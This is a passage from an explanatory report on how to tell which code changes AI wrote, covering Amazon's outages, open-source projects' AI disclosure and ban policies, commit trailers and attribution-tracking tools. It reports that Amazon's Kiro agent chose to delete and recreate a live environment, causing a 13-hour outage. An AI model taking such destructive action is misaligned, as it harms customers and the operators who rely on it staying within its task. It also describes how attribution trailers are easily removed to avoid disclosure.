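# Determining which code changes were written by AI, and whether oversight rules can depend on it

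## What the rules require and why authorship is hard to establish

Software developers now use AI tools for much of their programming, and some companies, open-source projects and public bodies want to treat the resulting code differently from code that people type themselves. Some ask contributors to disclose it, while others check it more strictly or refuse it. These authorship-based rules apply to a code change (a set of edits submitted together for review) because AI wrote it or helped to write it. Such a rule works only if someone can tell which changes fall under it, which is hard when a single change mixes human and machine work. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites an estimate that in early 2026 the adoption of coding agents, programs that can carry out a whole programming task, was close to 30% on the code-hosting site GitHub and 76% among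 new projects.

A change is AI-assisted if its developer used an AI tool at any point, even to complete one line. Code is AI-written if a model wrote it, even if a person edited it later. A public argument over outages at Amazon in March 2026 was partly about this difference.

### Amazon's outages and the rule it may or may not have had

Amazon's shopping site and app failed several times that month, once for nearly six hours. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported that a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault caused widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In it, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer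 to sign off any AI-assisted change. Under such a rule, whether an edit needs a second signature depends on how the engineer produced it, even if the resulting code is identical. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the newspaper had seen two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

Amazon disputed most of this. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the company told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers needed no such sign-off, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In its own statement, Amazon said that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting one user's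 error spread further than it should have, and it called the reports of new approval requirements false.

The two accounts of the causes conflict less than they seem to. Treadwell's note covered a period of months, while Amazon's statement covered the outages of about a week. Treadwell also counted AI-assisted changes, whereas Amazon counted AI-written code. An engineer who takes bad advice from an AI tool and types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change with no AI-written code. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, considered this a poor defence because the tool's advice had still helped to break a live system. The accounts contradict each other on the sign-off rule, though a rule that managers drafted and then dropped would be consistent with both.

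Amazon later announced risk-based checks, which applied to a change because of what it could break, whoever wrote it. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report about internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Although worry about AI was part of the background, in this description the extra checks depended on the system's tier and not on the use of AI. That fits what Treadwell had told staff, in documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg quotes, about adding "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the retail site.

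Amazon had reacted similarly to an earlier incident in its cloud business. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" behind a cost calculator for customers, which then stopped working for 13 hours. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and argued that badly configured access controls can cause trouble with any developer tool. Quinn describes the remedy as peer review for AI-generated production changes, which is a different rule. Whoever controls access to the live systems can enforce Amazon's rule, but Quinn's version requires someone to establish where each change came from.

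### How a change travels from editor to release

A developer writes code in an editor, and an AI tool, if the developer uses one, usually writes into the same files. The developer saves finished work to the project's permanent history as a commit, with a short message describing it, then submits one or more commits for review, on GitHub as a pull request. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the lines that the change adds and removes, asks questions and may require corrections. If a maintainer, a person who decides what enters the project, accepts the change, it joins the main version of the program. The project then builds a release for its users, or a company deploys the new version to its servers.

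Information about authorship is lost along this path. In the editor, the tool can in principle distinguish suggestions the developer accepted from lines the developer typed. The commit keeps only the resulting text, names, dates and the message. Git, the program most projects use to keep their history, has no standard field for marking a line as written by a model. It can show which commit last changed each line, but by default a developer who only re-indents an agent's line becomes its recorded author. Some projects also squash several commits into one when they accept a change, which can erase the division between an agent's commits and a person's.

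A missing mark therefore proves little. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that the maintainer closed as likely AI-generated, while the contributor insisted that they had used AI only for autocompletion. The available evidence could not settle who was right. The same paper cites a check of 6,618 pull requests that a research dataset had labelled as human. An explicit agent identifier appeared in 5.0% of them, a figure that excludes any agent-written pull requests without one.

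A label that correctly records who wrote a change also becomes a less accurate description of the program as the code is modified. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) traced who later modifies code that agents wrote. People made 88.6% of the later modifications to code from agents working under human supervision, and 85.7% of those to code from Devin, a more autonomous agent. These figures depend on what counts as evidence of an agent's authorship. When the researchers also counted an agent's name in a co-author line of the commit message, the human share for agent code overall fell from 87.7% to 83.7%.

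### What the rules ask for

The mildest authorship-based rule is disclosure. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies, most of them from popular GitHub projects, and found that 137 (48.8%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The Linux kernel project also asks for a label. Projects differ in how much AI use contributors must disclose. The maintainers of Keras, a machine-learning library, ask contributors to disclose the use of an AI coding agent "in any capacity", while those of the budgeting program Actual ask only about "a significant portion" of a submission. The *AI Policy* of ToS;DR, a project that grades websites' terms of service, requires disclosure "without exception" but exempts code completion. Its rule of thumb is that contributors must attribute the work if AI generated more than 20% of it.

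Extra review often follows from disclosure. ToS;DR asks for disclosure so that reviewers can set aside enough time for testing. At Godot, a free game engine, a maintainer told Outlook Respawn that disclosed AI use brings deeper scrutiny because reviewers "mechanically trust it less". The sign-off that the Financial Times reported at Amazon is another form of extra review. A loosely related condition, which Hora and colleagues found in 67.3% of policies, is a high level of human involvement. This usually means that the contributor must understand, test and be able to explain the change. A reviewer can check this by asking questions, without knowing exactly which lines came from a model.

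Outright bans are less common than one might expect from the public debate. In the same sample, 42 policies (14.9%) forbade AI in code contributions, and 83.3% permitted or encouraged it. The maintainers of the Zig programming language refuse any code or prose generated by a language model. In 2026 Godot announced a narrower ban, which covers autonomous agents and "substantial pieces" of AI-generated code. It allows menial help such as code completion, and contributors must disclose any other use. Godot's maintainers have tried to define "substantial". They consider the amount and complexity of the code, the contributor's experience and the part of the engine concerned, and they presume that anything under 15 lines is trivial. Several of those factors relate to risk, so even this authorship-based rule depends partly on how risky a change is.

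Rules that limit AI's share of all changes are rarer. The Rust programming language's new policy includes such a limit for the repository that holds its compiler and standard library. According to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, a "circuit breaker" pauses the acceptance of AI-authored changes once they pass half of all accepted changes in a six-week window. Applying the rule requires counting both the AI-authored changes and the total accepted. Companies that announce what share of their code AI writes must also decide what counts as AI-written, though less depends on their answer.

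The reasons for these rules also vary, which affects how exactly a project needs to know who wrote the code. Some projects worry about copyright, others about volunteers' time. The Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) criticizes contributors who paste a reviewer's comments into a language model and paste its answer back. Inspecting the code would not reveal this practice, which reviewers there regard as a breach of trust because they assume they are talking to a real person who wants to do good work.

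### How much AI is in a change

Line completion is one of the lighter forms of AI assistance. The developer starts typing, the tool proposes the rest, and a keystroke accepts it. But completion tools can now suggest much larger changes. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one user reported that GitHub Copilot's completion fixes typos and finishes a few words, but also suggests entire blocks and edits across several functions. Another user, who has a repetitive strain injury, relies on completion to save keystrokes and usually knows in advance what the line should be. Rust's policy, as a participant quotes it, treats a model's output the same whether it comes from a chat window or auto-completion. The policy allows trivial changes, meaning those for which there is no other way to write the code or the alternatives are nearly identical. Contributors must still disclose these changes,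 which the same participant thought was "probably overboard".

A developer who relies more on AI may ask a chatbot for a function and paste in the answer, perhaps after renaming a few variables. The chatbot may have no connection to the code editor. Agents can do more: they can read the project, write a whole change and run the tests while the developer supervises. Even these changes often mix human and AI work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 pull requests opened by four coding agents and found that agents had authored an average of 78.8% of the commits in each pull request. In 54.1% of the pull requests, agents had authored every commit; the rest had at least one commit that the researchers could not attribute to an agent. The researchers identified agents by account names and markers, so if a person had let an agent write a commit and then removed the marker, the commit would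 have counted as human.

In the most autonomous case, an agent finds its own task and submits a change that nobody requested. Many projects that otherwise welcome AI prohibit this. Hora and colleagues counted 26 such prohibitions, including one from the maintainers of Starship, a tool for customising the command line, who prohibit contributions from any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop".

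Some uses of AI do not fit on this scale because they leave no AI-written code in the program. A developer may discuss the design with a model and then write everything by hand, have a model write only the tests, or ask it to review a finished change. The design may be what matters most, and Amazon's wiki incident shows that advice alone can do harm. One open-source project's *AI Usage Policy* exempts AI used solely "as an advisory or educational tool" from disclosure, but a rule that covers any AI assistance would require the developer to disclose the design discussion.

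A few projects have tried to divide the range into levels, but their levels do not match. Among the policies that Hora and colleagues collected, the computer-vision library Kornia uses "AI-assisted" for help such as autocomplete, refactoring and drafts, and "AI-generated" where an agent produced most of the code. At SHAP, a library for explaining the output of machine-learning models, "assisted" means that the agent Claude implemented what the user directed. If a developer tells an agent what to build and submits the result, the change is therefore "assisted" at SHAP but "AI-generated" at Kornia. Kornia's maintainers admit that the boundary is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for getting it wrong.

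### One change, four percentages

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines. The developer deletes 40 of them, edits 20 of the remaining 60, and adds 40 new lines, 10 of which come from autocomplete. The finished change again has 100 lines: 40 unchanged from the agent, 20 written by the agent and edited by the developer, 10 autocompleted, and 30 typed by hand.

| What counts as AI's work | Lines | AI share |
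|---|---|---|
| Untouched agent lines | 40 | 40% |
| Untouched agent lines and autocompleted lines | 40 + 10 | 50% |
| All of these and the edited agent lines | 40 + 10 + 20 | 70% |
| The whole change, because AI had some part in it | 100 | 100% |

None of these figures is wrong. In the terms used above, 70 of the lines are AI-written and the change as a whole is AI-assisted. But a rule has to specify which figure to use, because that determines what happens to the developer. Under Kornia's scale, the agent wrote "most of the code" if the edited lines count as its work, but not if only the untouched ones do. ToS;DR sets a 20% threshold and leaves out autocomplete, so this change exceeds the threshold at either 40% or 60%. If the developer had edited 45 of the agent's 60 remaining lines instead of 20, the figure would be 15% or 60%, and the duty to attribute would depend entirely on whether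 edited lines count as the agent's. For a count of accepted changes, such as Rust's, the percentage must first be converted to a yes or a no. A project that accepted a thousand changes like this one could accurately report either that AI wrote 40% of its new code or that all of its changes were AI-assisted.

The counts also require different evidence. The 40% figure requires a saved copy of the agent's original output to compare with the final text. The 50% figure also requires a record from the editor, because an autocompleted line looks like any other. The 70% figure further requires tracing each edited line to its origin and deciding how much editing makes it the developer's own. Only the last count needs no such records, since the developer only has to confirm truthfully that AI was used. It is also the least informative for a reviewer, because it treats this change the same as one in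 which AI completed a single line.

There are four ways to address this difficulty. A project can ask contributors to label their own changes and rely on those labels. Coding tools can record who or what produced each line as it appears. A detector, a program that classifies code as human-written or AI-written from the code alone, would in principle work without honest contributors or tool logs. Or an organisation can set its checks by what a change could break, regardless of who wrote it, as Amazon did with its 335 systems.

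## The case for asking contributors to label their changes

The person who submits a change usually knows whether an AI tool helped make it, and can write that down in seconds. For Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, one sentence in the pull request description is enough. The project's *Pull Request Process* suggests "This PR was written in part with the assistance of generative AI". A contributor can also disclose help that leaves no trace in the code.

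A label gives reviewers information they used to get from the change itself. According to the Rust Blog, a polished and well-tested pull request once indicated that someone had put time and understanding into it, but with language models it no longer does. Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, from a self-driving software project, asks for disclosure because generated code looks plausible even when it is wrong, and reviewers adjust their scrutiny accordingly. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a function can discount its tidy appearance, try unusual inputs and ask the contributor why it works. Kubernetes has a similar rule for other tools, asking contributors who submit large edits from a search-and-replace or an automatic style checker to explain how they generated them, so that reviewers can repeat the steps.

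Labels can also help people who trace faults later. *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits* (PeskyPotato, 2026) quotes the developer Xe Iaso's argument that labels show over time which AI tools cause more problems. Such comparisons work to some extent even if many labels are missing. Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, 400 of them AI-assisted, and that 8% of the AI-assisted commits and 4% of the others introduce a fault. If contributors label a random half of the AI-assisted commits, the fault rate is 8% among the labelled commits and 5% among the rest. The gap is smaller than the real one but still visible. It could disappear, though, if more careful contributors are more likely to label.

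The last argument is that asking contributors about AI use makes lying about it a breach in itself. A contributor whom nobody asks can stay silent without breaking a rule, but one who is asked has to answer truthfully or lie. Rust's *LLM Usage Policy* concedes that many of its clauses are unenforceable and says its aim is to "remove plausible deniability". It cites money-laundering rules as background. A bank cannot check every customer's explanation of where a deposit came from, but prosecutors may find it easier to prove that the explanation was false than to prove the crime behind the money.

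### How a label gets into a commit

A contributor can put the label in a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message:

```
Fix crash when the settings file is empty

The parser assumed at least one line. Return early instead.

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane@example.org>
```

Git recognises lines of this form in the last paragraph of a commit message. One command can list every commit with an Assisted-by trailer, and an automated check can read the trailer on an incoming change and mark the change for closer review. Git does not check whether the trailer is true.

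Developers commonly use three trailers to label AI use. They had long used Co-authored-by to credit each other, and GitHub displays anyone named in it as an author of the commit. Assisted-by records help without claiming authorship, and the Linux kernel project asks contributors to use it. Generated-by suggests that the tool produced the text. The *AI contribution policy* of KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes, accepts any of the three. Software that counts AI-assisted commits across projects therefore has to look for all of them, under whatever names the tools use.

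Many coding agents add a Co-authored-by trailer automatically, according to KubeVirt's policy. This helps the case for labels, because honest contributors don't have to do anything, and anyone who wants to hide their use of AI has to remove the trailer. But the commit message is plain text, so a user can easily delete the line before committing or rewrite the message afterwards. Some tools also let users turn the trailer off. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, setting the attribution text to an empty string leaves the trailer out of later commits.

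A default trailer also shows little about how much the tool did. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes subproject, uses an AI reviewer called CodeRabbit. The project warns contributors not to accept CodeRabbit's suggestions with GitHub's "Commit suggestion" button, because that lists the bot as a co-author even if it corrected only one word.

### What a sign-off certifies

The Signed-off-by line in the example has the same format but a different purpose. With it, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about the right to submit the code. Many projects use it instead of a signed contract. Rich Freeman quoted the version that Gentoo, a Linux distribution, uses in the debate over Górny's *RFC* (2024), a proposal to ban AI contributions there. The contributor certifies that one of four things is true:

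1. They created the contribution at least in part and have the right to submit it under the file's free software licence.
2. It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable free licence, and that licence gives them the right to submit it.
3. It is a licence text, which anyone may copy verbatim.
4. Someone who certified one of these points gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

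None of this mentions tools, so a sign-off does not reveal whether the contributor used AI.

Projects cite accountability and copyright as reasons an AI cannot make the certification. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the kernel's rule bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by so that a human answers for every patch. A drafter of the AI policy for GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, wrote on the GCC mailing list in April 2026 that language models cannot sign off because nobody can hold copyright in their output.

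These reasons lead to different rules. If the only problem is that a program cannot make a promise, a person can review the code and make the promise instead, as the kernel requires. But if the code has no copyright owner, a person's signature does not obviously fix that, and GCC's maintainers decline most such code. Contributors may also have no way to know whether the second clause is true. Kenton Groombridge, a Gentoo developer, argued in the 2024 debate that it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify the licensing of what some AI tools produce.

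Kubernetes requires each contributor to sign a contributor licence agreement. In *Updates to the AI usage policy*, a message for the project's steering committee in April 2026, Cosgrove explained that an AI cannot sign it, so the project cannot accept an AI as co-author. The automated signature check used to skip co-authors but now covers them, so an agent's default Co-authored-by trailer makes it fail. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) explains that reviewers can then see that the change is not ready to merge.

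Brendan Burns of Microsoft objected that the project lets Dependabot, a program that updates dependencies, through the same check. He called recreating an agent's pull request under his own name "busy work". Benjamin Elder, speaking only for himself, replied that the foundation behind Kubernetes needs a human to refer back to for legal purposes. He presumed that Dependabot was acceptable because its updates are entirely mechanical. The check is an odd way to find AI use, because it stops contributors who leave the default trailer in place but passes those who delete it, whether or not they disclose anything.

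### Permanent history or a note to the reviewer

Kubernetes also forbids Assisted-by and similar trailers, although these do not claim authorship. The steering committee objected that a company could get a change accepted with its tool's name in a trailer, then advertise that Kubernetes uses and endorses the product. Cosgrove wrote that the project had already seen this trend. Contributors must put their disclosure in the pull request's description instead. A generic trailer such as "Assisted-by: LLM" would avoid the advertising, but it would not let anyone compare tools as Iaso suggests.

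Some kernel developers object to trailers for a different reason. In July 2026 Christian Brauner called the Assisted-by line "noise" and questioned why information that is mostly useful during review has to end up in the project's history. Pinchart, replying in *coding-assistants* (2026), did not see much value in the trailer either, but still wanted submitters to disclose AI use. He suggested doing so in the cover letter (the email that introduces a series of patches) or below the line of three dashes in a patch, since Git leaves out the text there when it stores the commit.

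PeskyPotato takes the opposite view, arguing that a note in a merge request will probably be lost later, whereas trailers stay with the code and software can easily read them. Kubernetes' own guide to pull requests supports part of this. It calls commit messages the "permanent record" and warns that pull request comments do not appear in the commit history. An investigator can often still find the original description on GitHub, but has to look up each change separately and interpret the contributor's wording.

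A note is therefore enough for a project that only wants to inform its reviewers, but a project that wants to trace faults or count AI-assisted changes needs a record that software can read. Rust's policy uses a third method, in which reviewers attach an "ai-assisted" label to the pull request. Software can count these labels without anyone adding a line to the commit message.

### What five projects do when a label is missing

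The policies of five projects range from disclosure to an outright ban.

| Project | AI-written code | How contributors disclose | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, main repository | Allowed if trivial; otherwise only by arrangement with a reviewer | In the pull request | Mid-2026 |
| Kubernetes | Allowed, except in large AI-generated changes | In the pull request's description; AI trailers forbidden | Updated April 2026 |
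| GCC | Refused above roughly 15 lines, except in tests | Assisted-by trailer | July 2026 |
| Gentoo | Refused | No procedure in the approved text | April 2024 |
| NetBSD | Refused without approval from the core team | By asking for written approval | May 2024 |

Rust's policy responded to three problems. Polish was no longer a sign of effort, contributors were answering reviewers with pasted replies, and the repository had a backlog of 1,281 open pull requests when the Rust Blog announced the policy in August. Until then, moderators had enforced unpublished rules inconsistently. Neither a full ban nor unrestricted use was realistic, because the project decides by consensus and its members disagree about AI.

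Rust contributors may use a model privately, for example to explain existing code, without disclosing it. They must disclose AI use in trivial changes, machine translation and finding bugs, and must verify any such bugs themselves. They may not submit documentation, compiler error messages or comments to other people that a model originally wrote. Larger AI-written changes are allowed as an experiment, but only if a reviewer agrees in advance, both contributor and reviewer fully understand the code, and the change is extremely unlikely to affect soundness. Soundness is the guarantee that safe Rust code cannot corrupt memory. Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from the soundness condition, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption.

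The policy also settles how to count edited lines: "No amount of editing can change how it was originally created." In the earlier example of a 100-line change, the 20 lines the developer edited would still count as the agent's.

Rust's *Reviewing with LLMs* explains what reviewers can do when a contributor doesn't disclose LLM use. The form for new pull requests will include the question "Did you use an LLM?", and a reviewer can close any request whose author deleted the question without answering. If a change is "obviously" a model's work but the author did not disclose it, the reviewer may close it but doesn't have to. The examples of obvious signs include descriptions that do not match the code and reports of useless tests. One example, listing the exact tests run, is weaker because a careful person might do the same.

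The main policy is more cautious about suspicion. It tells reviewers that their job is not "to play detective" and that style is not evidence. It also warns that people who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people and those who over-explain are the most likely to be falsely accused. Reviewers should usually report a suspicion to the moderators instead of accusing anyone in public. Only dishonesty about AI use carries a formal penalty, which is a warning at first and possibly a ban for repeated violations. Reviewers and moderators handle other breaches at their discretion.

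Kubernetes has no separate procedure for suspected concealment. A reviewer can ask questions about a change and close it if the author cannot explain why they made it, or if the author answers through an AI tool. Asking for an explanation requires no proof of who wrote the code, but a contributor who understands the change well can pass without disclosing anything. Rook, a storage project for Kubernetes, sets a lower standard of proof in its *AI guidelines*. Rook's maintainers will reject a contribution if they have "reasonable cause" to believe that no human oversaw it.

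GCC's *AI Policy* bars "legally significant" contributions that include or derive from a model's output. lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 15 lines and explains that there is an exception for tests because a bad test is much easier to remove later than bad code. Contributors may still use models for research, debugging and finding bugs if the output stays out of the contribution. The policy tells maintainers to presume good faith and to guide newcomers who have not followed the rules. It has no procedure for a missing trailer, but every contribution must come from a human who understands it and can answer questions about it, so a suspicious maintainer can start by asking some. The project will review the policy by the start of 2027.

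Gentoo's council unanimously approved a ban on 14 April 2024. As worded in Górny's *AI policy approved* (2024), it covers any content made "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. This is broader than GCC's rule because it covers AI-assisted work as well as AI-written text. The approved text has no procedure for suspected violations, so maintainers can only review changes as usual and ask contributors directly. The ban was still in force in 2026, when It's FOSS described it and a participant in Debian's *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) cited it as a precedent.

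NetBSD, a free operating system, places its rule on AI-generated code among its instructions on copied code. Developers who commit someone else's work must check with that person that they wrote all of it and copied nothing. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) records that NetBSD added a clause on AI that May. NetBSD's current guidelines still presume that code from a language model is "tainted" and forbid committing it without prior written approval from the core team. Under the general procedure for disagreements, a developer who suspects a breach asks the person who made the commit to withdraw it, and goes to the core team if that fails. The developer may not simply revert the commit.

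### The case for a ban

A ban on AI-written code depends more than any other rule on knowing who wrote a change. If a project only requires disclosure, an unlabelled AI-written change still goes through ordinary review, which may catch its faults. But when a project bans AI-written code for copyright or ethical reasons, even a flawless AI-written change breaks the rule, and testing can't show that. A ban also gives contributors less reason to be honest, because admitting to AI use gets their change rejected.

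Supporters of bans accept this difficulty for several reasons. Górny's first reason was copyright, because companies had trained their models on large amounts of protected material and the tools might produce code that Gentoo could not legally use. His second was quality. He argued that models write plausible nonsense and that a project cannot count on every contributor to recognise the risk. His third was ethical and included AI's energy use, job losses and spam. GCC has a further concern about copyright, according to lechynte.srht.site. The project's licence works through copyright, so code without a human author could make the licence harder to enforce.

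Other projects emphasise the people who review the code. *LLM policy* (Troxel, 2026) describes how GDAL, a library for geographic data, first required contributors to understand and control what they submitted, then replaced this with something close to a ban. It did so mainly because its maintainers had limited time and disliked dealing with machines, and because some code had errors that were very hard to spot. Strudel, a program for making music by writing code, adopted a ban in October 2026, using GCC's policy as a starting point. *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development* (McLean, 2026) says the ban lets volunteers presume they are dealing with other people. The ban does not cover private use as long as the output stays out of the project.

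The usual objection to a ban is that nobody can enforce it. Even Sam James, who supported Gentoo's proposal, worried that it was "slightly performative" because it relied on honesty. Górny replied that he did not think reliable detection was possible and would not want to pursue suspicious contributions even if it were. He said the aim was to state that the project did not want AI contributions and "to kindly ask users not to do that". Eli Schwartz added that telling people not to do something reduces poor submissions, even if it does not stop people who act in bad faith.

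How well this answer works depends on why the project has the rule. If the aim is to save reviewers' time, every contributor who complies helps, and a ban that half of them ignore may still be worthwhile. The answer is weaker if the aim is to avoid copyright problems, because one undisclosed change could introduce the material the project wanted to keep out. The project could at least show that it had forbidden such code and that the contributor had broken the rule. NetBSD's presumption similarly makes the person who commits the code responsible for seeking approval.

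Bans can also exclude useful contributors. Matt Jolly, a Gentoo developer recovering from a repetitive strain injury, said in the debate that a ban would reduce his ability to contribute, since a model could write routine code that he would otherwise have to type. Schwartz thought dictation software would meet the same need without supplying the content. James was willing to allow AI help with commit messages, but could not immediately think of wording that would allow only that.

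Some evidence from individual maintainers suggests that asking works. According to lechynte.srht.site's summary of the GCC debate, a maintainer of manual pages said that when he confronted contributors he suspected of using AI, they admitted it, and some rewrote their patches by hand while others left. He said that AI use by newcomers was easy to recognise in non-trivial changes. A developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, disagreed. He thought that a competent programmer's work with a recent model was indistinguishable from unaided work, and systemd had dropped its own labelling requirement as pointless. The summary points out that maintainers who say they can always tell only know about the cases they noticed. It concludes that a ban mostly affects honest contributors, since reviewers would reject bad code anyway and good AI-written code goes unnoticed.

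Debian, another Linux distribution, voted on these arguments in August 2026. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the proposal for a ban addressed enforcement by describing the ban as "a statement of intent" that the community would follow in good faith. A rival proposal described bans as counter-productive and unenforceable. The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have amended the project's founding Social Contract, but voters preferred "none of the above" to it by 257 to 144. A narrower proposal to refuse only AI output needed just a simple majority and lost to the winning option by 251 to 139. The winning option encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but does not require them to.

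## The case for having tools record authorship

A label depends on contributors remembering how they made a change and being willing to write it down. A coding tool can instead save which model wrote a line, and in which conversation, when an agent inserts it. A day later the developer may have forgotten which lines they typed, and nobody can reliably work it out from the text. Git AI is an open-source extension that adds such records to Git. Its makers call "detecting" AI code an anti-pattern and rely on agents to mark what they write.

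Automatic records can also be much more detailed than a label. "Assisted-by: LLM" applies to a whole commit, but a tool can record which model wrote a given line and link to the conversation that produced it. Someone tracing a fault could then read what the developer asked the model to do.

Companies have mostly built these systems to find out whether AI tools are worth their price, though, with oversight as a secondary use. Git AI's makers list the return on coding agents as its first benefit. According to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help measure the impact of code from Codex, its coding agent. A record that misses a tenth of the AI-written lines is accurate enough for judging a budget, but not for deciding whether a particular change needs a second reviewer.

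### From suggestion to commit

Telemetry is the usage data that a coding tool records automatically. It can record when the tool shows a line of code, when the developer accepts it, when the tool inserts it into a file, when someone edits or deletes it, and whether it is still there at commit. Only committed lines reach the project, but many reports count lines at an earlier stage.

GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* describes Copilot's counts of lines suggested, added and deleted. These counts fit code completion well, because the developer either accepts a suggestion or ignores it. An agent edits files directly, often several after a single prompt, so GitHub counts its edits as lines added and deleted but never as suggestions. In the sample report, 345 agent edits added 2,342 lines and deleted 947, with no acceptances. The chat panel displayed 86 lines, and the developer copied or applied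 5. An acceptance rate calculated from this report would leave out nearly all the code that AI wrote.

Counting inserted lines has the opposite fault, because many of them never reach the project. Claude Code's "lines of code accepted" metric excludes rejected suggestions but doesn't subtract lines deleted later. A developer who accepts 500 lines and discards them an hour later still has 500 on the dashboard. When Git AI reached version 1.0, its founder argued that a useful count must follow each line through the commit, any later merges and the pull request into the finished product.

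Cursor, a code editor built around AI, reports how many lines in each commit came from its AI features. In a sample response from Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 came from Tab (code completion), 40 from Composer (chat), and 30 from neither. By this count, AI wrote 75% of the new lines. *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* examined the database that Cursor keeps on the user's computer and found 86,763 entries, one for each chunk of AI-written code, and AI percentages for 301 commits. The name of the main table suggests that Cursor stores a short fingerprint of each chunk.

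This tracking has had gaps. In a request on Cursor's forum, *Add background agent commits to AI code tracking API*, a customer wanted to label pull requests with the share that Cursor had generated. The figures were "completely off" because they left out commits from Cursor's background agents, which work without a person at the keyboard. An authorship-based rule would most need to catch those commits.

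Claude Code's contribution metrics infer authorship from the finished change. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a team merges a pull request, the software looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. It then compares the added lines with the text from those sessions, ignoring capitalization, extra spaces and quotation mark style. It skips generated files and lines of three characters or fewer, and it does not credit Claude with code that a developer has changed by more than 20%. If any line matches, the pull request gets the label "claude-code-assisted" on GitHub.

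That label appears only after the merge, too late for an oversight rule to use it to send the change to a stricter reviewer. Anthropic also counts only high-confidence matches and calls the result an underestimate. That caution is sensible in a report on productivity, but under an authorship-based rule, every omitted match is a change that does not get the required check.

GitHub and Anthropic both list gaps in their counts. Copilot's line counts omit users who have an old version of the editor or plug-in and those who turn off telemetry, although GitHub may still count the latter as active users from its server records. According to GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, the data also leave out Copilot Chat on GitHub's website and the mobile app. Claude Code's contribution metrics cover only members of the organisation's own account and code hosted on github.com, and they are unavailable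 to organisations that have told Anthropic to retain no data.

### Marking individual lines

Usage reports give totals, so they can't show what wrote line 14 of a file. That requires line-level attribution, a record that ties each line to its source. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard meant to let tools from different companies read each other's attribution records. A record identifies a version of the project and lists ranges of lines in each file. Each range can have a contributor type ("human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown"), the name of the model and a link to the conversation. "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

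The line numbers in a record are correct only for the version of the code that the tool recorded. To look up a line later, a program uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit and finds the range that contains the line. A record can also include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, so that software can recognise a block that someone has moved but not changed.

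The draft leaves two difficult problems to toolmakers: where to store the records, and how to preserve them when developers combine or rewrite commits. It also excludes copyright and code quality from its aims, so even complete records would not settle the licensing worries behind the bans at Gentoo and GCC. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* lists Cognition, the company behind Devin, and Google's agent Jules among the standard's supporters. *Agent Trace* (April 2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reported early interest from teams and rated the standard "Assess", the firm's category for technologies worth exploring.

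Git AI does store the records and carry them forward. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the files with its previous checkpoint and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks lines that change between the agent's turns as human. When the developer commits, it gathers the marks into a Git note, a piece of text that Git attaches to a commit without altering the commit or its message. The core of a note looks like this:

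```
src/settings.py
  session_1  8-13,20-31
  session_2  14
```

In this example, one agent session wrote lines 8 to 13 and 20 to 31, and another wrote line 14. The note also records the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session. Because the note leaves the commit message unchanged, it avoids the complaint of some kernel developers that AI trailers clutter the history.

However, notes are easy to lose. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, so squashing several commits into one creates a new commit, while the notes stay attached to the old ones. Git AI detects such operations and rewrites the notes, usually within a tenth of a second. Its documentation lists gaps, including Git's own command for renaming files. Git AI (2026) listed several fixes in June: records from forks (contributors' own copies of a project) are now kept after merging, notes stay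 on the right commit after a squash, and the tool records some Cursor edits that it used to miss.

### How one line loses its record

Suppose a model writes this line to fix the crash on an empty settings file:

```
if not lines: return DEFAULTS
```

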